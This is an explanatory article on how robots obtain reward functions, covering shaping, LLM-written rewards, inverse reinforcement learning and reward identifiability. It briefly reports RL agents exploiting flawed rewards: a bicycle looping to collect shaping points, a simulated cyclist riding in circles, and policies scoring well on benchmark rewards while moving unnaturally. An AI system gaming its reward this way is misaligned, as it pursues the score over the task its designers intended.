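# Reward discovery in robot learning: how robots get reward functions from demonstrations and video

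## Why a robot's reward is hard to write by hand

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of those numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. A board game already defines winning, which can serve as the reward, but physical tasks such as pouring or folding come with no such rule, and for most of them nobody can write one down as a formula. Reward learning is the part of robotics that gets the reward function from other evidence, such as recordings of people doing the task, photographs of the finished result, the order of frames in a video, or the judgement of a large pretrained model.

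### The vocabulary, with two cups

Suppose a robot arm holds a full cup over an empty one and should pour 200 ml into it without spilling. The *state* $s_t$ is everything at moment $t$ that affects what happens next, including the arm's joint angles, the positions of the cups, and the amount of water in each. The robot usually gets only an observation of the state, typically a camera image and perhaps its own joint angles. The *action* $a_t$ is the command for the next fraction of a second, here the speed at which the wrist turns. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the robot draws its next action from those probabilities. The record of observations and actions from one full attempt is called a *trajectory* or rollout.

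The reward function attaches a number $R_i$ to the $i$-th step of the trajectory. Training tries to raise the expected *discounted return*:

$$V^\pi(s)=E\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots\right]$$

This is the average total reward over many attempts that start in state $s$ and follow policy $\pi$, with later rewards given less weight. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and twenty actions a second, a reward five seconds away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now, so a prompt pour scores higher than a slow one. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical statement of an RL problem, consists of the states, actions, reward, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

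The obvious reward for pouring is 1 if the attempt ends with 200 ml in the cup and a dry table, and 0 otherwise. This *sparse* reward describes the task correctly, but it is nearly useless at the start of training, when the arm moves at random and thousands of attempts in a row score 0. An attempt that almost got water into the cup scores the same as one that threw it across the room. A *dense* reward gives a number at every step, so it can show whether the robot is making progress. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that because the true measure of success is sparse and hard to learn from, experts usually replace it with a dense reward that they find by trial and error. Of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function that way.

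### Every term needs a measurement

A dense reward that worked on a real robot shows what the designer has to supply. The arm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) had to hook a door handle and pull the door open, with this reward:

$$r=-c_1\,d(h,e)+c_2\left(d_i-d(q_o,q)\right)-c_3\,u^\top u$$

The first term penalises the distance between the gripper $e$ and the handle $h$. The second compares the door's orientation $q$ with its orientation when open, $q_o$; the offset $d_i$ makes the term positive once the door moves the right way. The third penalises large commands $u$. The designer has to choose the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, which set how much each term matters. Two robots that pooled their experience learned the task in about two and a half hours, and the final policy opened the door in all 20 trials. Before that,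 learning stalled for a while with the hook near the handle and the door shut, a position that already satisfies the first term. According to the paper's discussion, the task would have been substantially harder with only a binary success signal.

The gripper's position can be calculated from the joint angles, which every arm measures, but the door's orientation can't, so the researchers fixed an inertial sensor to the back of the door. For pouring, a sensible reward would penalise spills and the gap between 200 ml and the volume $v$ in the target cup. But $v$ can't be calculated from the joint angles either. The camera image is a grid of colour values, none of which directly measures how full the cup is, and they may change very little as clear water fills an opaque mug.

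Designers have mostly dealt with this by adding sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking liquids, accelerometers for doors and motion capture for moving objects. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (2016), four arms learned to open doors from camera images, but a sensor on the far side of the handle provided the score they trained on. A person first guided the arm through the motion so that the researchers could record the sensor's reading for an open door. Training required the sensor, although the finished policy could open a door without one.

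In *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, Schenck and Fox (2016) considered how a robot could measure the liquid it pours. A scale under the cup lags by one or two seconds and doesn't show where the liquid is. Force sensing in the arm needs more precise torque sensors than their robot had. So they heated the water, filmed it with a thermal camera aligned to an ordinary one, and used the thermal images to label which pixels were liquid. With those labels they trained one network to find water in colour images and a second to estimate its volume. On a bowl and two mugs that the networks had trained on, the robot missed the target amount by 38 ml on average, which would be nearly a fifth of a 200 ml pour. They used the estimate in a simple feedback controller, without reinforcement learning, but a reward for pouring would need the same estimate.

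Singh and colleagues object that this work must be repeated for each new task and limits learning to places fitted with sensors. Someone could write a vision program to compute the reward instead, but a policy that learns directly from pixels was supposed to make such programs unnecessary.

A simpler option is to reward something the robot can already measure. Singh and colleagues tried this as a baseline on a cloth-draping task, a small version of laying a tablecloth. The arm starts with the cloth in its gripper above a box and has to lay it over the box without creases. The baseline's reward was based on the gripper's distance to a chosen goal point. The robot learned to move the gripper straight to that point, but the cloth did not end up draped, because no straight path drapes it. The reward may not fully explain the failure, since the baseline policy also had no camera and knew only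 where its gripper was. Still, a reward that depends only on the gripper gives a draped cloth and a crumpled one the same score when the gripper is in the same place, so the robot cannot learn the difference from that reward. With camera images and a reward learned from pictures of draped cloth, the same arm succeeded in all ten test trials.

### Hints that leave the best policy alone

A designer who can measure progress may want to add hints to a sparse reward, but badly chosen hints change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which hints are safe. In a lecture on that paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction and nothing for moves away, a move forward and a move back net +1, so the bicycle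 can repeat these two moves forever instead of finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this kind of behaviour in 1998. Their simulated cyclist, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that rates each state, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

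$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses telescope. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in every state that ends an attempt, a condition that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect where an attempt starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus for transitions can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

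For the cups, let $\Phi$ be the fraction of the 200 ml already transferred, with $\gamma=0.99$. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 earns $0.99\times0.5-0.4=0.095$, and tipping the same water back out loses 0.104. The discounted total of the round trip is about $-0.008$, the same as for holding still at 0.4 for two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement by noting that single steps around a loop may earn a positive reward, but their discounted sum is the same boundary term for every policy, so the robot gains nothing by looping.

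How much shaping helps depends on the potential. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return achievable from each state, but training is meant to find that function, so designers use rough guesses instead. In one of the 1999 experiments, on a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8, the guess was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. Even guesses of this kind shortened learning substantially. On a real table the earlier difficulty returns, because computing $\Phi$ also requires the fill level. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, so if that reward favors the wrong policy, the shaped reward will too.

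### Reward minus log-probability

Many of the methods for learning a reward assume a slightly different objective from the plain return. Singh and colleagues write it as

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}E\left[r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

The quantity $-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$ is large when the policy rarely chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are, so this *entropy-regularised* objective increases with both the robot's reward and the variety of its actions.

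A one-step problem shows the effect. The probabilities that maximise $\sum_a\pi(a)\left[r(a)-\log\pi(a)\right]$ are

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{r(a')}}.$$

If one way of gripping the cup earns 1 and another earns 0, the best policy uses the first 73 percent of the time. Under the plain objective, it would use the first every time. Multiplying both rewards by ten raises the share to 99.995 percent, so the scale of the rewards matters here, whereas under the plain objective only the ordering of returns does. Shaping still doesn't change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a proof that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the fraction that gives each action's probability.

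Singh and colleagues chose this objective partly because it tends to yield stable policies on real robots. It is also convenient for inferring a reward from observed behaviour. A person who usually pours well but is occasionally clumsy behaves much like a policy of this exponential form, so one can look for the reward that would make that behaviour probable.

### Letting a language model write the formula

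Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code and had it write sixteen reward functions at a time. They trained policies on these functions and gave GPT-4 statistics from the training so that it could revise the best one, repeating the process for five rounds. The resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) matched or beat expert code on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. These reward programs compute with variables such as an object's position and rotation, which a simulator supplies exactly, so the reward "does not need to handle perception", as Xie and colleagues write. When they moved two trained policies to a real arm, they had to estimate the cubes' positions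 with a segmentation model and a depth camera. A stronger coding model would not remove this need, because a real scene does not supply the program's inputs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such methods, still runs entirely in simulation, and some of its policies score well on the benchmarks' own rewards while moving in ways that human raters call unnatural.

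### Copying the actions, or learning what they were for

If people can demonstrate the task, the robot might not need a reward. *Behavioural cloning* treats each demonstration as a list of observations paired with the demonstrator's actions, and trains the policy to give those actions high probability, as one would train an image classifier on labelled photographs. It needs no trial and error, and it may well be enough for a task with plenty of good demonstrations recorded on the same robot.

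A policy trained to copy demonstrations can fail after a small error. If it tilts the cup slightly too fast, it soon reaches situations the demonstrator never encountered, and the recordings contain no action for them. A reward function can still score those situations, so the robot can practise there and improve, possibly beyond the demonstrator's level. It can also score failed attempts. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a score that tracks progress can also be used to detect failures as they happen, choose among candidate attempts, and filter training data.

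A reward can also transfer from one body to another. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) filmed a person opening a door by hand. The video contained no motor commands for a robot to copy, but they learned a reward from its images, and a robot arm used that reward to work out its own way of opening the door through practice. This practice takes robot time, and the policy may learn behaviour that scores well only because the reward is wrong.

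### What a reward can be learned from

The evidence differs mainly in how much work it asks of people and in what it leaves out.

- Demonstrations with actions, which a person records by steering the robot remotely or by moving its arm directly.
- Video without actions, including video of human hands. There is far more of it than of robot recordings, but the bodies and camera angles differ.
- Pictures of the finished task. Singh and colleagues started each of their real-robot tasks from 80, and then had the robot ask a person 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions about its own results during training.
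- The order of frames in a successful recording. If later frames are closer to completion, the clock provides labels for free; a long pause in the middle breaks the assumption.
- Scores from people, who may rate progress, mark the moment of success, or sketch a curve of how an attempt went.
- Comparisons, in which a person or a model picks the better of two attempts. These are easier to give than scores, though somebody still has to turn them into numbers.
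- A sentence describing the task, which a pretrained vision-language model can check against the camera image.
- Simulator readings such as object positions. They are cheap and consistent, and they cover only what the simulator represents.
- Failures, which researchers collect from weak policies or manufacture by cutting successful videos short, reversing them or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

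Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off in human labelling. People notice things that a clock or simulator doesn't record, such as whether a grasp is stable or a contact is acceptable. But labelling every moment of a long task by hand is slow and subjective, and two annotators may disagree about how far along a pour is.

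## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for good behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward that recorded behaviour optimises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published three algorithms for this problem. They intended them for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

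In its original form, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that everything in the Markov decision process is known except the reward, so a robot has to know what its actions do before it can infer what the demonstrator wanted. The robot also has the demonstrator's behaviour, either as a full policy or as a set of recorded trajectories.

### Rewards that make the demonstrator right

Suppose the demonstrated policy is the best possible one, and let $a_1$ be the action it takes in each state. If the reward depends only on the state, every action in a given state has the same immediate reward, and the actions differ only in which states they lead to. So $a_1$ is the best choice exactly when the average value of the states it leads to is at least as high as for any other action.

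Those values depend on the unknown reward in a simple way. Write the rewards of all states as a list $R$ and the outcome probabilities of action $a$ as a matrix $P_a$. The values of the states under the demonstrated policy satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, and solving for $V$ gives $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The requirement on the reward, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains for non-specialists, is then

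$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

Only $R$ is unknown here, so each row is a linear inequality. Many rewards satisfy all of them. For example, suppose a world has two states, cup at the target and cup elsewhere, and two actions. One action brings the cup to the target or keeps it there, and the other takes it away or keeps it away. If the demonstrator always chooses the target, the inequalities reduce to $R_{\text{target}}\ge R_{\text{elsewhere}}$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this inequality, as do 5 and 4.99, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy.

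To fix this, they preferred rewards that make the demonstrator's actions clearly better than the alternatives. For each state they took the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one. They added up the gaps and subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. With a cap on the size of each reward, a standard linear-programming solver can find the maximum. In the two-state world with rewards between $-1$ and 1, the quantity to maximise is $2(R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{elsewhere}})-\lambda(|R_{\text{target}}|+|R_{\text{elsewhere}}|)$. Any $\lambda$ below 2 gives rewards of 1 and $-1$, and any $\lambda$ above 2 brings back the useless answer of zero for both. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, because the demonstrations don't determine it.

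Ng and Russell also described a version for recorded trajectories, which repeatedly compares the demonstrator's estimated return with the returns of policies found so far. Course slides from Brown University (2024) call it an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. All three algorithms assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell listed imperfect demonstrators as an important problem for later work.

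### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward and asked only for a policy that earns as much of it as the expert does. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of the state that the designer chooses in advance:

$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s).$$

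For a car, one feature might be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane. The designer knows the features but not the weights $w$, so the method suits someone who can list what matters in a task but can't say how much each item matters.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the return. Add up each feature over an attempt, with the usual discount, and average over attempts. The resulting list of $k$ numbers is the policy's *feature expectations*,

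$$\mu(\pi)=E\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right],$$

and the policy's expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The same sum over the recorded demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$. This doesn't require the expert's actions, only the states.

Now suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng scale the true weights $w^*$ so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, and the difference in return then satisfies

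$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

This does not require knowing $w^*$. If the robot matches the expert on every feature, such as how often it collides and how much time it spends in each lane, the two earn the same return under every possible weighting. By the same inequality, a policy that exactly matches a mediocre demonstrator's features is no better than the demonstrator.

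To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing weights and solving for a policy:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with $\|w\|_2\le1$, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t\le\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise run reinforcement learning with those weights as the reward, add the resulting policy to the collection, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

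Step 2 searches for a reward under which the expert outperforms every policy the learner has tried. Step 4 then finds the policy that does best under that reward. When no reward weighting makes the expert better than all the collected policies by more than $\varepsilon$, some mixture of those policies has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The robot can follow this mixture by picking one policy at random before each attempt and using it throughout. Alternatively, a person can inspect the collected policies and choose one.

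Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also gave a formula for how many demonstrations are enough even in the worst case. With 15 features, an allowed error of 0.1 in the average reward per step and 95 percent confidence, it gives about 19,000 trajectories. Their experiments needed far fewer.

One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. The IRL learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Another method copied the expert's recorded action in each cell and moved at random in unfamiliar cells, and it needed many more demonstrations. It had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells, while IRL had to learn only 64 reward weights. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because IRL also used an exact model of how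 moves work on the grid and the copying method didn't.

The other experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car always drove faster than the traffic. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For each style, the researchers ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator never hit another car, and the learned policy spent 0.01 percent of its time in collisions. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent 11.7 percent of the time in collisions and the learned policy spent 13.3 percent.

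The learned weights also seem to reflect what each driver was trying to do. Two of the demonstrations had the same collision rate, 6 percent. In one, the driver left the road and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored whatever was there. The weight on collisions was 0.108 for the driver who aimed at cars and 0.009 for the one who ignored them. But Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory makes guarantees about the policy's return, not about any particular set of weights.

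### What IRL contributed to the helicopter

The early robot success usually associated with this method is autonomous helicopter flight. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues flew a competition model helicopter, about 1.4 metres long and weighing 13 pounds, through four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before. These were a forward flip, a sideways roll, and two "funnels", in which the helicopter circles sideways at a steep pitch with its tail or nose towards the centre. The helicopter could repeat the flips and rolls without pausing to recover.

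A human pilot flew first, and the researchers used the recordings to fit a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. Five minutes of flight data were enough for the flips and rolls. The reward had 24 features, mostly squared deviations from a target position, speed and orientation, plus squared control inputs and squared changes in those inputs. A control algorithm computed the best controller for the fitted model and the chosen feature weights, and sent ten commands a second to the real helicopter.

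The researchers meant to get the weights from the 2004 algorithm, but its loop kept proposing weights that were unsafe to fly. The algorithm's guarantee covers the collection of policies at the end, not each policy along the way, and on a real helicopter a bad intermediate policy means a crash. So they mostly set the weights by hand, comparing the features of the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and raising or lowering the weights of those that differed most. They describe this as following the philosophy of the algorithm but not its strict formulation. For the flip, they chose the costs by hand in about an hour. The helicopter work is good evidence for learning from a pilot and for comparing features with an expert's, but weaker evidence that IRL alone can set 24 weights on a physical machine.

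The group's later work moved further from inferring weights. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, kept the best five or so, and treated them as noisy versions of one flight path the pilot intended. They estimated that path and rewarded the helicopter for staying near it. A fairly wide range of reward functions then worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the estimated path. They could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour, and the controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better. But a target path suits tasks that are the same every time. Abbeel and Ng had noted in 2004 that nobody can drive on a motorway by repeating an earlier drive, because the traffic is different.

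### Maximum entropy: a probability for every trajectory

Feature matching has its own ambiguity. When an expert's demonstrations are slightly inconsistent, as people's are, usually no single optimal policy reproduces their average features. The learner then has to mix several policies, and many different mixtures may give the same average. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, among those that match the expert's average features. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the demonstrations.

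The rule leads to a definite formula. Assume for now that each action has only one possible outcome. Let $f_\zeta$ be the list of feature totals along trajectory $\zeta$, and $\tilde f$ the average of those lists over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ under the conditions that $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f$ and that the probabilities sum to 1. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature and a multiplier $\eta$ to the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

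$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\eta=0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

The multipliers are the reward weights, and $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the total reward of the trajectory. Under this model, people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. This is the exponential rule of the entropy-regularised objective, applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions.

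To fit the weights, one looks for the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their average log-probability is

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta).$$

The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is $\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$, which is just the average feature total that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta,$$

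the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the model predicts more collisions than the demonstrations contain, a gradient step lowers the weight on collisions. The steps stop when the two sides agree, and at that point Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, so the model's behaviour earns the same return as the expert's. When actions have certain outcomes, $L$ has no false peaks in which the search could get stuck.

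**Noisy demonstrators.** In Ng and Russell's inequalities, one poor action by the demonstrator counts as proof that the action was optimal. Under the exponential model, every trajectory has some probability, so a poor action lowers the likelihood of the data a little and the other demonstrations can outweigh it. Economists reached the same model by assuming that a person always picks the best option, but that each option's value includes a random shock the observer can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with shocks of a standard form, this account and the entropy account predict identical behaviour, so recorded choices can't distinguish them. Both accounts assume that mistakes are random and that those losing a lot of reward are rare, so a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time will appear to want that outcome.

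Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They represented the road network as over 300,000 segments, with 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Over 7,403 test trips, the model's most probable route between the start and destination shared an average of 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The average was 72.4 percent for the fastest route, 75.3 percent for an earlier margin-based method, and 77.3 percent for a model that applies the exponential rule to each turn separately.

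The turn-by-turn model can give equally good routes different probabilities. For example, if two of three equally good routes share their first street, the model splits the probability evenly between the two possible first streets. The two routes that share a street then get a quarter each, and the other route gets half. The model over whole trajectories gives each route a third.

### The cost of the normalising sum

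The difficulty is $Z(\theta)$, which adds up a term for every possible trajectory. A robot that chooses among ten actions twenty times a second has $10^{20}$ possible trajectories in its first second. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards from the end. Let $Z_s$ be the sum over all ways of continuing from state $s$. Each such sum follows from those of the next states:

$$Z_s=\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{r(s)}Z_{s'}.$$

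The share of $Z_s$ that comes from action $a$ is the probability of taking $a$ in state $s$ under the model. A second pass runs forward from the starting state, using these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature counts in the gradient. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory instead of exponentially.

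Both passes still have to go through every state, and they must be repeated after every gradient step because the weights have changed. This is feasible for a road map, but an arm with seven joints, each divided into 100 positions, has $10^{14}$ configurations, not counting the objects on the table. The largest published application also involves roads, where a map already lists the states and the result of each turn. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), reports that Google Maps fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. For robots, later methods mostly estimate the sum from sampled trajectories, usually with a neural network as the reward.

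Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. The backward formula above includes outcome probabilities, but Ziebart and colleagues present it as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a quick pour earns 2 half the time and $-2$ the other half, and a slow pour always earns 0. Both average 0. The formula gives the quick pour a weight of $\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12e^{-2}\approx3.8$ and the slow one a weight of 1, so it predicts the quick pour 79 percent of the time, as if people could choose which outcome they get. The successor method, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages over outcomes before taking the exponential and predicts 50 percent. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

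### A cup, a laptop and two paths

Researchers have used the maximum entropy model on a real robot arm that had to hold a cup upright and avoid carrying it above electronics. The method, outlined in course slides from the University of Washington (2020), replaces the arm's continuous space with a graph of possible configurations, which makes the sum over paths practical to compute, and then smooths the resulting path. The reward had about 95 features, including distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper and whether an object was electronic. A version with two features is small enough to work out by hand.

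Suppose the arm can reach a cup's place on the table by a path of length 4 that passes over a laptop, or by a path of length 6 that goes around it. In ten demonstrations, nine go around and one goes over. Let $p$ be the penalty for passing over the laptop and $c$ the penalty per unit of length. The path over the laptop has a total reward of $-4c-p$ and the detour has $-6c$. The sum $Z$ has only two terms and cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

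$$\frac{P(\text{around})}{P(\text{over})}=\frac{e^{-6c}}{e^{-4c-p}}=e^{\,p-2c}.$$

The demonstrations put this ratio at 9, so the fitted penalties must satisfy

$$p-2c=\ln9\approx2.2.$$

A method that assumes every demonstration is optimal would have to assign the two paths the same reward because people chose both, so one careless trip would cancel out the evidence from the other nine. The exponential model uses the proportion of trips on each path, which gives the detour a reward 2.2 units higher.

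The equation has two unknowns, so it doesn't determine both penalties. A laptop penalty of 2.2 with no length penalty satisfies it, and so does a laptop penalty of 4.2 with a length penalty of 1. The solution that gradient ascent finds depends on where it starts. With both penalties at zero, the model takes each path half the time and expects 0.5 laptop crossings and a length of 5 per trip. The demonstrations average 0.1 crossings and a length of 5.8. The gradient is therefore $-0.4$ for crossings and $+0.8$ for length, so the first step penalises crossings and begins to reward long paths, because the demonstrated paths were longer than the model expected. Every later step keeps the same proportions. The search ends with a laptop penalty of 0.44 and a bonus of 0.88 for each unit of length, which fits the data perfectly even though rewarding length makes no sense. If the designer rules out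 bonuses for length, the same search ends with a laptop penalty of 2.2 and no length penalty.

These rewards agree about the scene in the demonstrations. Now let a larger laptop stretch the detour from 6 to 8. The odds in favour of going around become $e^{\,p-4c}$:

| Laptop penalty $p$ | Length penalty $c$ | Detours at length 6 | Detours at length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 4.2 | 1 | 90% | 55% |
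| 0.44 | −0.88 | 90% | 98% |

The disagreement also affects a robot that maximises its return. With no length penalty, the robot will never carry the cup over the laptop, however long the detour. With penalties of 4.2 and 1, it will do so as soon as the detour is longer than 8.2. A thousand more demonstrations at the original table would only make the estimate of the 9-to-1 ratio more precise. Demonstrations with the longer detour would give a second equation, in which $p-4c$ equals the logarithm of the odds observed there. In this two-feature model, the two equations determine both penalties.

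## What demonstrations leave undetermined

If we assume only that the demonstrator is optimal, the zero reward fits any demonstrations, because every policy is optimal under it. A reward that gives a fixed amount for whatever the demonstrator did, and nothing for anything else, fits just as well. The maximum entropy model excludes the zero reward, because under that model a person with no preferences would pick actions at random. But many different rewards still fit, even with unlimited demonstrations.

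### How far behaviour fixes the reward

Under the maximum entropy model, let $V(s)$ be the best value achievable from state $s$, entropy included, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ first. The demonstrator's policy is then $\pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Taking logarithms and writing $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,E\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right].$$

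Enough demonstrations reveal $\pi$, and known dynamics let one compute the average over next states. Nothing in the data reveals $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function of the state can take its place, and the resulting reward still reproduces the policy exactly. Two rewards therefore fit the same behaviour exactly when, for some function $\Phi$,

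$$\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)=\gamma\,E\left[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\right]-\Phi(s).$$

The right-hand side is the potential-based shaping bonus, averaged over next states. Shaping was already known to leave the policy unchanged. The new part is the converse, that any other change to the reward changes the policy. Kang traces an equivalent result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the reward consists of 10,000 numbers, but the policy supplies only 9,000 independent ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined. The formula also assumes the weight on entropy is known. If it isn't, the overall scale of the reward is undetermined too.

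Demonstrations also say nothing about events that never occur. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* covers rewards that depend on the next state as well as the action, and there an impossible transition can carry any reward at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and motor commands, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when

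$$\tilde r_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\psi_t(s)-E\left[\psi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\right]+n_t(s,a).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is a potential that may change over time (with the opposite sign to $\Phi$), and $n_t$ is zero on everything the demonstrator visits. A maximum entropy demonstrator eventually tries every action, so in theory it misses only the states that can't be reached from the starting positions, but fifty real demonstrations also miss many reachable states.

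Much of this ambiguity can be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* defines a data source as good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Training a policy in the same environment as the demonstrations meets this criterion, at least under the theorem's assumptions, but training in a changed environment may not.

### A corridor with a movable wall

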